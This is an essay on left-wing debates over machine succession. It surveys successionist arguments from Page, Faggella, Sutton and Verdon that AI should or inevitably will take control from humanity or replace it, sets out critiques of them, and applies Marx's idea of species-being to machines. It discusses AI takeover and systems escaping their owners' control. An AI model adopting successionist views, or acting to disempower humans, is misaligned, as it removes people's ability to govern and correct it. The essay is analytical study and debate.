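# Humanist and antihumanist positions on the left about machine successors to humanity

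## What machine succession means and which parts of the left are in dispute

Machine succession is a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take humanity's place, either as the ones who decide what happens next or as the inhabitants of the world. Successionists think this would be good, or at least that nobody should resist it. Since the 1930s, writers on the left have argued over whether the hope of a free society depends on some idea of what a human being is. Marxist humanists say it does. Several later currents weakened or rejected that connection, so it is unclear whether they leave any grounds for objecting to machine succession. Most of the founding texts of these currents never discuss machine successors, so their implications for the subject have to be inferred from their premises.

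The AI industry is already debating the question. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at Meta and OpenAI were publicly opposing a handover of society to superintelligent AI, which some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect and in many cases favour. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected Mills's report the same day and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

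### Four changes that go under one name

People who talk of machines "replacing" humanity may mean any of four changes. Machines may take over people's work. They may come to rule, in the broad sense of deciding where society goes. People may turn into something else, by merging with machines or copying their minds into software. Or people may die out and leave machines as their successors.

People could lose their work to machines without losing power. If machines did all the labour and everybody owned them in common, people could still vote on what the machines were for, and some socialists hope for this. People could also keep their jobs and lose power. According to Mills, Amodei suggested in 2024 that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. The scientists would still have jobs, but they would work under a machine. Castro finds a similar distinction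 in Amodei's reply of November 2026, between machines governing people and machines doing more of the work and analysis on their own, and adds that the industry finds the two increasingly hard to separate.

Turning into a machine successor is also different from being displaced by one. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), a persistent critic of Silicon Valley's attitude to human extinction, contrasts people who want "posthumans" to be transformed versions of ourselves, with enhanced bodies or uploaded minds, with people who would build autonomous systems from scratch and let them take over. Torres thinks biological humans disappear either way, and so objects to a vocabulary that singles out only the builders of separate machines. Some of those who want posthumans, however, want them to live alongside ordinary people. Torres finds this implausible,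 arguing that posthumans would have no use for a species that consumes resources they could use themselves. Someone can reject this prediction and still want the enhancements.

A single remark can leave it unclear whether the speaker wants machines to replace humanity. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace the species. But Mills reports that Musk also expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, which suggests that humans would survive.

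In control succession, humans survive but no longer control the future. In experiential succession, humans are gone and machines are the only beings whose lives matter.

The key word in the definition of control succession is "steer". Control succession begins when people can neither take back the work they have given to machines nor decide what that work is for. A government that lets software set bus timetables or read mammograms still has control, because people can do both. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a version of control succession that many people in San Francisco's AI circles call "handover" and regard as one of the better possible futures. In it, a godlike AI takes charge, and humans are kept in comfort but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation.

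Experiential succession requires machines that have experiences, because a life matters, in the sense meant here, only if things can go well or badly for the one who lives it. If machines have no experiences, a planet where they run factories after people are gone does not qualify. Animal lives also matter in this sense, so a world of conscious machines and whales would not meet the definition.

Expecting either outcome does not make someone a successionist. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI lab who foresees the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He says it is not the outcome he prefers, but he sees no other option once superintelligence exists. This is a forecast, and he would become a successionist if he also concluded that nobody ought to resist.

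### Three meanings of "humanism"

Much of the quarrel on the left is about humanism, and the word covers at least three separate commitments.

Humanism can mean a theory of what explains history. On this theory, humans have a nature or essence, and we understand a society by asking how it expresses or frustrates that essence. A humanist of this kind might say that people need to create freely, that wage labour denies them this, and that the denial drives them to revolt.

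It can refer to the claim that human beings have a worth that nothing else shares, or shares to the same degree.

And it can name a political aim, a society arranged for the freedom, dignity and full development of the people in it.

The French philosopher Louis Althusser encountered humanism as both a political aim and a theory in the communist politics of the early 1960s. The Soviet Union had proclaimed the slogan "All for Man" and taken up the political aims of individual freedom, respect for legality and the dignity of the person. Althusser (1964) observed in *Marxism and Humanism* that members of the workers' parties were also searching *Capital* and Marx's early works for a justification of socialist humanism's theoretical claims, which he attacked.

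Someone can reject one of the three and keep the others. A historian who thinks that class structure explains everything and human nature explains nothing can still campaign for prisoners' rights. Someone who thinks that only human wellbeing counts might hand the government to a machine because it is better at providing wellbeing. This person keeps the claim about value but drops self-government from the political aim. Teslo quotes an odder combination from the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and treats humanity as an intermediary step. Taken literally, this explains history by a human purpose but implies that humans are expendable.

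The label "antihumanist" is therefore a poor guide to where a person stands on machine succession. Control succession conflicts with humanism as a political aim, provided the aim includes people governing themselves. Welcoming experiential succession conflicts with the claim that human beings have a worth nothing else can match. Neither conflicts directly with any theory of what explains history, so a theorist who rejects the idea of a human essence may have given up nothing needed to oppose machine succession. Marxist humanists, however, think the political aim cannot last without a theory of human nature to support it, and they may be right.

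### The currents on the left

Marxist humanism took shape after Marx's *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844* was published in 1932, and it reached its height in the 1950s and 1960s. Its adherents base their critique of capitalism on human nature and its free development. They draw on the young Marx's notion of species-being, a being that makes its own life activity an object of conscious will. *Marx's Concept of Man* (1961), by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, is a well-known statement of the position.

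Theoretical antihumanism, the opposing thesis, holds that a human essence explains nothing about history. Althusser, a leading theoretician of the French Communist Party, put it forward in the 1964 essay and a year later in the book *For Marx*. He distinguished the thesis from any attitude towards actual people.

Marxist transhumanism is smaller and more recent as a named position. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human beings, even to the point of leaving the body behind, and most of them in recent decades have been friendly to capitalism. Steinhoff and Kjøsen (2021) argue that this alliance is an accident of history in *Marxist Transhumanism or Transhumanist Marxism?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *New Proposals*. They trace transhumanism back to early twentieth-century socialists such as the physician Alexander Bogdanov and the scientists J. B. S.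 Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Contributors to the issue disagreed about whether Marxists should reclaim transhumanism. Jeff Noonan argued that transhumanists want to overcome the finitude of organic life while Marxists want to overcome class oppression, and that these goals cannot be combined.

Critical posthumanism is a current in the humanities whose members deny humans a privileged place above animals, machines and nature. Its reference points include Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), written as a contribution to socialist feminism, and N. Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), though Haraway has since refused the posthumanist label. Herbrechter tries to make clear in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* that critical posthumanists want to get past humanism, with its belief that humans are exceptional, and do not, as the name might suggest, want the human species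 to be superseded.

Rational inhumanism and xenofeminism both have ties to accelerationism, the view that technological or capitalist development should go further and faster. Left accelerationists want to turn that development against capitalism, while right accelerationists want to free capitalism from constraints. The philosopher Reza Negarestani set out rational inhumanism in 2014. Its central claim is that anyone committed to reason is thereby committed to repeatedly revising what "human" means. The collective Laboria Cuboniks introduced xenofeminism in 2015 with a manifesto for a feminism that embraces technology and refuses to treat anything as fixed merely because it is natural. Some of the contributors Steinhoff and Kjøsen brought together regard xenofeminism as the best available fusion of Marxism and transhumanism.

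These groups attack different versions of humanism. Althusser attacked its theory of history. Critical posthumanists mainly attack the claim that only humans have worth, or that humans have more worth than anything else. Negarestani and the xenofeminists object to the assumption that "human" has a settled meaning. Their objection could call each of the three commitments into question, depending on how far they revise that meaning.

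### Four test cases

Positions this different are hard to compare unless they are applied to the same situations. The four cases below are thought experiments made up for that purpose, and none of the authors named above proposed them.

- Case A: Machines govern, and they govern well. People live comfortably.
- Case B: Over several generations people freely choose to merge with machines, or to have machines as their heirs, until no unaltered humans are left.
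- Case C: Firms compete, and the ones that use machines in place of people win. People become redundant, their numbers dwindle, and the machines go on producing.
- Case D: Humanity is gone. A society of conscious machines flourishes, and its members live as equals.

Case A is control succession with every other complaint removed. It resembles a proposal by the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, to build a godlike AI, make sure it is fully aligned with human interests, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo replies that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. Case A also sets aside the real-world doubt that anybody could verify the machine's good intentions. Nobody is hungry or ill-treated, so anyone who still objects must value self-government for its own sake, as well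 as for the good results it tends to bring.

In case B, the human species comes to an end through free choice, without violence or orders. The case includes both merging with machines and machine heirs, because a current that accepts gradual change in the human body may still object to a separate being taking a child's place. Case B turns into case C when people are pressured into the change. If enhanced workers outcompete the rest, for example, people may "choose" enhancement because they can't make a living without it. *Compound Brain or General Intellect?* (Popowich 2021), an article in the same issue of *New Proposals*, quotes a 2019 book on AI and capitalism by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, which warns that those who had left the human condition would make obsolete anyone who declined to follow.

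In case C no one decides on succession, and the machines need not want it either. Each firm does what it must to survive, and together these decisions produce a world in which people are not needed. Popowich reports a reading of the right accelerationist Nick Land that comes close to this, in which the fusion of capital and AI frees capital from human beings, the reverse of what Marxists had hoped for. If the machines are conscious, the case ends in experiential succession once the last people have gone; otherwise, production continues for nobody's benefit. Marxists disagree about whether such an economy could still be called capitalist.

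Case D is the form of experiential succession most attractive to a socialist, because the machines are conscious and none of them dominates another. The case omits how humanity ended, since almost everyone condemns a massacre and that judgment would obscure their view of the outcome itself. The remaining question is whether, if a classless society is worth having, it matters that no human being lives in it. Answering that it does not matter does not imply that anyone may bring such a society about. A person could admire the machine society and still do everything possible to prevent the human extinction that came before it.

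## The argument for accepting machine successors

Successionists make their case mostly in talks, interviews and social media posts, and they seldom spell out every step. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

- A being's worth does not depend on its species, or on whether it has a body of flesh.
- Machines could have better lives than humans, or create more of whatever makes the world valuable.
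- People ought to promote value impartially, without favouring themselves or their own kind.
- So if a future of machines would contain more value than a human one, people should welcome it.

Some successionists add that machine succession is inevitable, or that it continues a trend running through the history of the universe. This is a separate argument, since someone could accept everything in the list and still think that humans can easily stay in charge.

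The list also doesn't show why machines should replace humans. If machines can have good lives, that is a reason to create some of them, but it does not follow that anyone else should die out. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes, bases his argument for replacement on scarcity. He argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. On this view, creating a better life makes up for the loss of an existing one. Many people who think everyone's wellbeing counts equally would still reject that, because they care about wellbeing for the sake of the particular people who have it.

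Four men have made parts of the argument well known. Google co-founder Larry Page is associated with the claim about species. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is associated with the claim that machines could be worth more than people. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), argues that succession is inevitable. The physicist Guillaume Verdon appeals to thermodynamics.

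### The charge of speciesism

Animal advocates have used the word "speciesism" since the 1970s to mean discounting a being's interests merely because of its species. If it is wrong to ignore a pig's pain because the pig is not human, the reasoning goes, it is also wrong to ignore a machine's pain because the machine runs on silicon.

Page's use of the word is famous, but the evidence for it is second-hand. In April 2026 Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company and was suing OpenAI, told a court that OpenAI exists because Page once called him a speciesist, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk also testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. The quarrel took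 place at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, according to a news report that Scott Alexander quotes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Truthdig quotes, gives a milder version of Page's view, in which digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and things will almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Someone can be that optimistic without being indifferent to human deaths.

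The charge of speciesism works against anyone who says that a conscious machine's suffering counts for nothing, but not against someone who simply objects to being replaced. If species is irrelevant, the humans who would die count as much as the machines that would live, and calling those deaths "fine so long as AI survives" violates that principle too. When people extended moral concern to slaves, women and animals, they did not ask those who already had it to give it up. The charge also assumes that the machine has interests, which is why Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains the insult as caring more about humans than about "a potentially sentient AI".

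Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, accepts much of the criticism of older humanism but still opposes succession. In a 2026 interview with Sigal Samuel of Vox, she said that humanists had wrongly denied feelings, intelligence and moral standing to other living things. In her view, they overlooked how far humans depend on a larger living system, but correcting that mistake gives no reason to replace humans. Vallor would be glad to share the planet with many more kinds of minds. She sees no principled reason why a machine could not have a mind, though she thinks today's language models only imitate one. Her position shows that the claim about species, taken alone, does little to settle whether machines should succeed humans.

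### Machines that would be worth more

Faggella wants people to build what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so far superior to humans that they would want it to take their place. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended and described it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026).

In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He said the flame may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humans may not be its best carrier. He suggested that if AI could take it much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, people should let it. The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing.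 Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

The guests wanted different futures. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution and theirs. He accepted that only a select group of people would make it through, so his plan fits poorly with case B, where everyone chooses freely. A researcher from a major AI company thought it acceptable for no humans to survive, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. This is little consolation, since a library also preserves human writing. Samuel considers the movement highly influential and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. But Carson was there too, so we can't infer much from attendance about how many people in those companies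 agree.

Anyone who claims that successors would have more value has to say what makes something valuable. Faggella says it is "potentia", roughly the powers a being has to persist and to act. Others in the technology world say it is complexity or intelligence. An essayist who opposes successionism pointed out in 2026 that maximising the measurable candidates gives absurd results. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can reproduce a thing, is highest for random noise, and entropy is highest when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas.

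The essayist illustrates the problem with a story in which a man walking in a forest meets a "forest successionist", who offers to replace the trees with plastic plants and the birds with drones. The walker objects that real plants grow, smell nice and rustle in the wind. The successionist promises artificial plants that do all of this even more, and calls the walker's attachment backward. The essayist thinks the walker is right to refuse, because nobody can list everything that makes a forest good, or love or happiness, and a replacement built from such a list will lose whatever the list left out.

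Several readers were not persuaded. One said that plastic made the case too easy and described a forest that really would be better, with trees the size of coastal redwoods, streams, glowing mushrooms, more animals and no ticks. This reader pointed out that loggers and an invasive fungus have already made most American forests poorer than they were 500 years ago, and asked why anyone should object to a change that made them richer. The same reader imagined someone who comes to know an AI as compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and would rather leave the future to it than to children of their own. That person would be acting out of ordinary affection, not to maximise a formula. Another reader felt no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of machines.

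The forest analogy is a good objection to maximising a single quantity, but it does not apply to a successionist who wants a rich and varied machine world. However, a better forest is better for walkers and animals who are still around to enjoy it, while experiential succession removes the people who are supposed to agree that the new world is an improvement.

### Better for whom?

Successionists deal with this by asking people to judge from no particular point of view. Faggella told the symposium to ask "the cosmic questions". Sutton, in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, suggested setting aside being human and taking "the point of view of the universe". The phrase goes back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who used it to argue that one individual's good matters no more than another's.

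The British philosopher Bernard Williams attacked this way of thinking in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argued that things matter to someone, and the universe is not someone, so it makes no sense to call humanity either important or unimportant from the cosmic point of view. People therefore need no cosmic justification for caring about human beings. Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the universe would be better off without us. He thought the only question left to ask a human being who was inclined to agree with them was "Which side are you on?" Samuel makes a similar argument in Vox, saying that value is always value to someone and that human beings are valuable to themselves.

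A racist could also ask which side we are on. Williams answered that racists usually feel obliged to invent further reasons, such as the supposed stupidity of the people they despise, whereas "she is a human being" needs no further reason. That is a fair description of how people argue, but it doesn't prove that they are entitled to argue that way.

Williams removes the supposed duty to the universe to make way for the machines in case D, but he gives no reason to call their world worthless. Even if value needs someone to value things, that someone need not be human. The machines enjoy their lives, and those lives are valuable to them.

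Vallor's objection to the universal point of view is more practical and concerns where people should put their effort. She told Vox that taking this view distracts people from needs in front of them, and compared the promise of future abundance to the old Christian teaching that people should put up with feudal conditions and wait for heaven. Successionists could reply that whoever lives in the distant future will have needs too.

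Successionists do not stick to the impartial view themselves. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children". Sutton asked a *Wall Street Journal* essayist, whose essay is excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. He told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. But parents favour their children because the children are theirs, which is a reason an impartial judge must ignore. If kinship can justify letting machines inherit the future, humans can also appeal to their kinship with one another when they object. Patel added that kinship does not make an heir safe, since the Nazis were human and nobody would hand them the future for that reason.

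### Inevitability and cosmic history

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

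The middle steps look much stronger in late 2026 than they would have a few years ago, but the first and fourth are weaker. The first rests on the political fact that no authority can now coordinate humanity, yet governments have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous technologies without forming a world state. The fourth is that intelligence brings power. Sutton remarked in the same interview that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states, but he did not suggest that the people who do have influence are the most intelligent. Property, armies and law also decide who holds power, and people can write laws under which a very intelligent system owns nothing and commands nobody. It is uncertain whether they could enforce such laws against a superintelligence, but Sutton assumes in his fourth step that they could not.

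Sutton's aims are also in tension. In a 2023 talk that Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI, but he told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. Succession is inevitable only if people cannot refuse it, and in that case it is hard to see what their agreement would add. According to Rifat, the speakers at the 2023 event agreed that cultures and individual decisions can alter the course of technology.

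James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, argues in an essay for *Noema* that people who accept advanced AI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and so let a small group of technologists determine the future. Predicting that a technology is inevitable can help bring it about.

Sutton also places intelligent machines in a longer history. Dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. He calls living things "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Now humans are designing intelligent machines that will design others in turn, and Sutton told Patel that people should be proud of bringing about one of the great transitions in the universe. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends courage and a sense of adventure.

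Verdon looks for the direction of history in physics. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, with some debt to the right accelerationist Nick Land. Verdon's statement of its principles, which Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), draws on the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis of "dissipative adaptation". England started from a result in statistical physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process in reverse:

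P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

Here W is the work done on a system, ΔF is the change in its free energy (the energy available to do work), T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. W − ΔF is the energy that escapes as heat. A process becomes exponentially less likely to run backwards as it loses more energy this way. England proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy therefore tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it, and that this may help to explain how life began.

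Verdon goes much further, writing that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and that e/acc should help this process along. But the theorem only compares a process with its own reversal, so it does not rank a future of machines above a future of humans. Nor does it involve intelligence or consciousness, and a process with neither, such as a forest fire, can also dissipate a great deal of energy.

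Even if the trend is real, it does not follow that anyone should support it. The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step, and both cosmic stories do this. Every person's death is inevitable, but nobody treats that as an argument against medicine. Sutton partly concedes the point when he tells Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel replies by comparing succession to a revolution, saying that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what sort of change was on offer before supporting it.

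People disagree about whether e/acc is successionist. An issue of its newsletter quoted by Truthdig calls human flourishing a core value, and the investor Garry Tan has denied that the movement wants to replace humans with robots. But Verdon has agreed that the consciousness e/acc hopes to preserve need not be human. He is therefore willing to accept experiential succession, which is a weaker position than trying to bring it about.

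### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Kulveit tries to explain why people find such arguments attractive. He treats ideas as competing for room in people's minds, and one way an idea can succeed is by relieving a painful tension. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they build it anyway and want to think of themselves as good. They may grieve at the thought of human skills becoming obsolete, and dread extinction. They have also grown up believing that technology makes life better, and want to be on the winning side of history. Successionism relieves these tensions by presenting the builders as heroes and the loss of humanity as progress.

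The argument for accepting machine successors draws on existing attitudes and movements. Kulveit mentions contempt for humans as mere apes, guilt over the environment, campaigns against racism and speciesism, and the fascist cult of strength. AI systems are a new influence because they can spread ideas themselves, and chatbots that claim to be conscious benefit from the belief that they deserve moral consideration.

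None of this shows that successionism is false, and Kulveit says he is setting that question aside. He does think the ideas are false and dangerous, and he gives some direct objections in an appendix. One is that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had defended the forms that are likely to happen soon. A commenter complained that Kulveit had offered psychological explanations for his opponents' views before answering them, and that he could have written much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken almost any ideology. If so, the method weakens true beliefs as well as false ones.

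Left-wing critics, too, should be cautious about dismissing a view because of its origins. Marxists have long explained ideas by the interests they serve, and Vallor, in her Vox interview, calls the new antihumanism a symptom of loneliness and failing institutions. She may well be right about the causes, but a view people adopt for those reasons can still be correct.

### What a left position could attack

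The left could attack the successionist case at four places.

- Impartial value. A socialist could say, with Williams, that human beings need no cosmic reason to stand by one another. The difficulty is that socialists also ask workers to care about strangers in other countries, and they often do so on impartial grounds. They would need to explain why solidarity should cross every border between humans and stop at conscious machines. It may be easier to accept impartial concern and reject the idea that one life can make up for another.

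- Inevitability. A left critic could reply that companies, investors and governments choose to build these systems and could choose differently. Marxists who once called socialism inevitable would have to give up that style of argument as well.

- Ranking by intelligence. Sutton has asked why AI should not be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than they are. Applied among humans, the same principle would let the clever rule everybody else, and few people on the left would accept that. An egalitarian can admit that the machines in case A govern better than people would and still deny that this gives them a right to govern.

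- Silence about owners and builders. Sutton does worry about concentrated power. He told an audience in Singapore, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control, which authorities might abuse. But a few companies that own the most powerful machines are also a concentration of power. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) introduces the subject by suggesting that some of the world's richest men may be deciding the fate of humanity. Sutton would like some AIs to be more like citizens than tools, yet a citizen whom a company owns can hardly act freely. If the successors in case A remained company property, their government would be government by shareholders. If they belonged to nobody, their makers would first have to give up the most valuable things they had ever built, and successionists have said very little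 about why they would.

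## Species-being: Marx's idea of the human and whether a machine could share it

An egalitarian who denies that clever machines have a right to govern still has to say what people lose when a machine governs them well. Marxist humanists find an answer in species-being, an idea Karl Marx worked out in Paris in 1844. The main text is "Estranged Labour", the unfinished final section of the first of his *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*. It is about factory workers and their employers. Marx did not consider a machine with purposes of its own, so readers have to infer what his premises imply for one.

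### From the product to the species

Marx begins with what he calls an economic fact, that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce. Their labour goes into objects that their employers own, and those objects add to the employers' power. He compares this to religion, in which people keep less for themselves the more they put into God.

In the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts*, Marx objects that the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel treated the very existence of objects outside the mind as a kind of estrangement. Marx replies that any living creature with a body and needs has to act on things outside itself. It follows that people do not alienate themselves merely by putting their knowledge and effort into a machine, however powerful it becomes. Alienation begins when they lose the machine and face it as a hostile power.

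Marx moves from the product to the work, reasoning that if someone else owns the product, the worker must already have been giving away the activity of making it. People avoid such work "like the plague" when nothing compels them to do it. They feel free only at home, or when eating, drinking or having children.

To explain why this is so bad, Marx needs an account of what humans are. He says the character of any species lies in its life activity, meaning what its members do to live. An animal does not distinguish itself from this activity, but humans make theirs an object of will and consciousness, so they can ask whether to live as they do and decide to live differently. Marx concludes that "free, conscious activity is man's species-character".

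Marx finds evidence for this in the way people make things. Bees, beavers and ants build too, but he says an animal makes only what it or its young immediately need. People also make things when no physical need drives them, and he thinks they truly produce only then. An animal builds to the standard of its own species, while people can work to the standard of every species, for example by building a hive for bees or a pond for fish. They can also shape things according to what he calls the laws of beauty.

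All this making depends on nature, which Marx calls humanity's "inorganic body". People get food, heating, clothes and shelter from it, as well as material for science and art. They depend on it much as they depend on their own organs, and must keep up a constant exchange with it or die.

Wage labour turns the relationship between life and activity upside down. The activity that ought to express a person's life becomes a way of paying for food. Marx distinguishes four forms of alienation:

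- Alienation from the product: what workers make belongs to someone else and strengthens that person's hold over them.
- Alienation from the activity: they work under compulsion, for another's purposes.
- Alienation from species-being: conscious activity, which makes them human, becomes a mere means of staying alive, and they lose nature as a field for it.
- Alienation from other people: they come to see one another through the positions they occupy at work.

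Marx returned to the comparison with animals in *Capital Volume One* (1867). A bee builds cells that would embarrass many architects, he writes, but even the worst architect has the advantage of imagining the building first. The architect then has to keep steady attention on that plan until the work is done. Marx adds that the less people enjoy the work, the more they have to force their attention.

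### Three readings

Does any of this apply only to humans? Marx's wording supports three readings, which lead to different conclusions about machines.

On the membership reading, only humans count as species-beings. Marx says that "man" is a species-being, and in *Capital* he calls purposeful labour "exclusively human". In the *Third Manuscript* he defines communism as the recovery of the human essence "through and for man". The philosopher Schuringa notes that Marx does not write in the plural that human beings are species-beings. His sentence describes the human as a kind of living thing, much as "the bee makes honey" describes bees and remains true when a particular bee makes none. Newborn babies and people too ill to plan or work are therefore included, because they belong to the kind whatever their individual abilities.

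But Marx says that humans are species-beings *because* they make their life activity an object of will, and a reason like that could apply to another kind of creature. The membership reading makes his long comparison with animals pointless. It also invites the charge of speciesism that Larry Page is said to have made against Elon Musk. In case D, it implies that a flourishing society of conscious machines contains no species-beings, whatever the machines do, solely because of their ancestry.

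On the capacity reading, any being that makes its life activity an object of will is a species-being. AI agents already plan a piece of software, write it and check the result against the plan. If architects differed from bees only in having the result in mind beforehand, these agents would be like the architects.

Marx asks for more than a plan, however. In *Capital* the worker "realises a purpose of his own" and holds his will to it. An AI agent usually takes its purpose from a customer, but so does a bricklayer, and Marx says that working for a capitalist does not change the general character of labour. By the same reasoning, a machine that had a will and worked to order would still be a species-being, though an alienated one. It is hard to know whether a machine has a will, and good planning doesn't settle the question.

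The word "life" in "life activity" may be a harder requirement for a machine to meet. Ng (2024) argues in *Gattungswesen, Stoffwechsel und Naturschranken* that species-being involves self-consciousness about the form of living activity and its natural limits, which both enable and constrain certain powers. Marx's pages on Hegel give this some support. He describes a human being as a "suffering, conditioned, and limited being", like animals and plants, whose hunger is for something outside the body. He calls passion a human power straining towards its object.

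A data centre needs electricity and cooling, but presumably does not feel the lack of them. On a demanding version of the capacity reading, a machine would have to feel need and know its own limits. Today's systems may well fail that test. Marx gives no argument that only a creature of flesh and blood could pass it, though someone who follows Ng could insist that a machine would first have to be alive in some fuller sense.

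He also says that people can realise themselves as species-beings only through the cooperation of humanity and as a result of history. A solitary superintelligence would have trouble meeting a similar condition, but the machines in case D might meet it if they worked together and had a history of their own. On the capacity reading, a Marxist can therefore value their society.

On the self-emancipation reading, people have to win freedom for themselves, and no successor can hold it for them. Marx writes in the *Third Manuscript* that a being is independent only when it stands on its own feet, and that anyone who lives by the grace of another is dependent. He describes all of world history as humanity's creation of itself through labour. He also observed that French socialist workers who met for instruction and propaganda came to need one another's company, so that the means became an end.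 On this account, people become fit for a free society partly by struggling for it. Twenty years later, Marx opened the rules of the First International, an association of workers' organisations, by declaring that the working classes must conquer their own emancipation.

The remark about living by another's grace is weaker evidence than it looks, because Marx was explaining why people find it hard to give up the idea of a divine creator, and applying it to a machine ruler extends his point. He also says in "Estranged Labour" that the emancipation of the workers contains the emancipation of everybody, which must include employers who fought against it. Children, too, enjoy freedoms that their grandparents won. The reading therefore can't rule out benefiting from another's victory, but it can still mean that a successor's freedom is no substitute for one's own. If humanity died out unfree and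 machines then built a classless society, the machines would have emancipated only themselves.

The capacity reading concerns who can be free and the self-emancipation reading concerns how they become free, so a Marxist can hold both. Together they fit the manuscripts better than the membership reading does. They also imply that a machine with a will of its own would have a claim to free itself from its owners, which is awkward for AI companies, and that workers would have the same claim against a machine that ruled them.

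### Can a machine be the alien power?

Marx argues that if the product does not belong to the worker, it must belong to someone else, and he identifies the owner by elimination. People in Egypt, India and Mexico built temples in the service of gods, but he says the gods alone were never the lords of labour, and neither was nature. He concludes that "only man himself can be this alien power over man", and adds that work which torments one person must give another satisfaction.

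Marx's list of candidates does not include an AI system that controlled factories and gave orders to the people in them. A Marxist can reply that such a system merely represents its owners. Marx says that religious estrangement appears in the layman's relation to the priest, and the machine could similarly be a god whose priests are the shareholders.

Several recent writers support that reply. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), which applies Marxist theories of work to the study of how people use computers, treats the machine as capital in physical form. Other people's labour went into it, and the worker has to keep to its rhythm. On this view, a courier who takes instructions from an app is taking them from the company behind it. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) goes further and argues that AI *is* humans in a "fetishised" form. Fetishism is Marx's word for mistaking a relationship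 between people for a property of a thing. The paper defines AI as any arrangement that hands some part of human mental labour to machines, and observes that this often needs a hidden person to make it work. Nieto, in *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication*, similarly describes language models as human communicative powers and social relations made into an object, and argues that capitalism turns this into alienation.

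These descriptions fit systems that companies own and direct. They don't show that a machine could never be a power in its own right, because people can lose control of what they make. Whether the owners can switch the machine off, sell it or take the proceeds is a more practical test than where it came from. Marx's claim holds while they can, because the machine is still their instrument, but calling it their representative no longer explains anything once they can't.

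Marx himself gives a less personal picture in the *Third Manuscript*, where "an inhuman power rules over everything", capitalists included. An industrialist has to compete or go under, so no individual is really in charge. But that power consists of people's dealings with one another and would disappear if those dealings changed, whereas a machine that ran its own mines and defended its own power stations would not.

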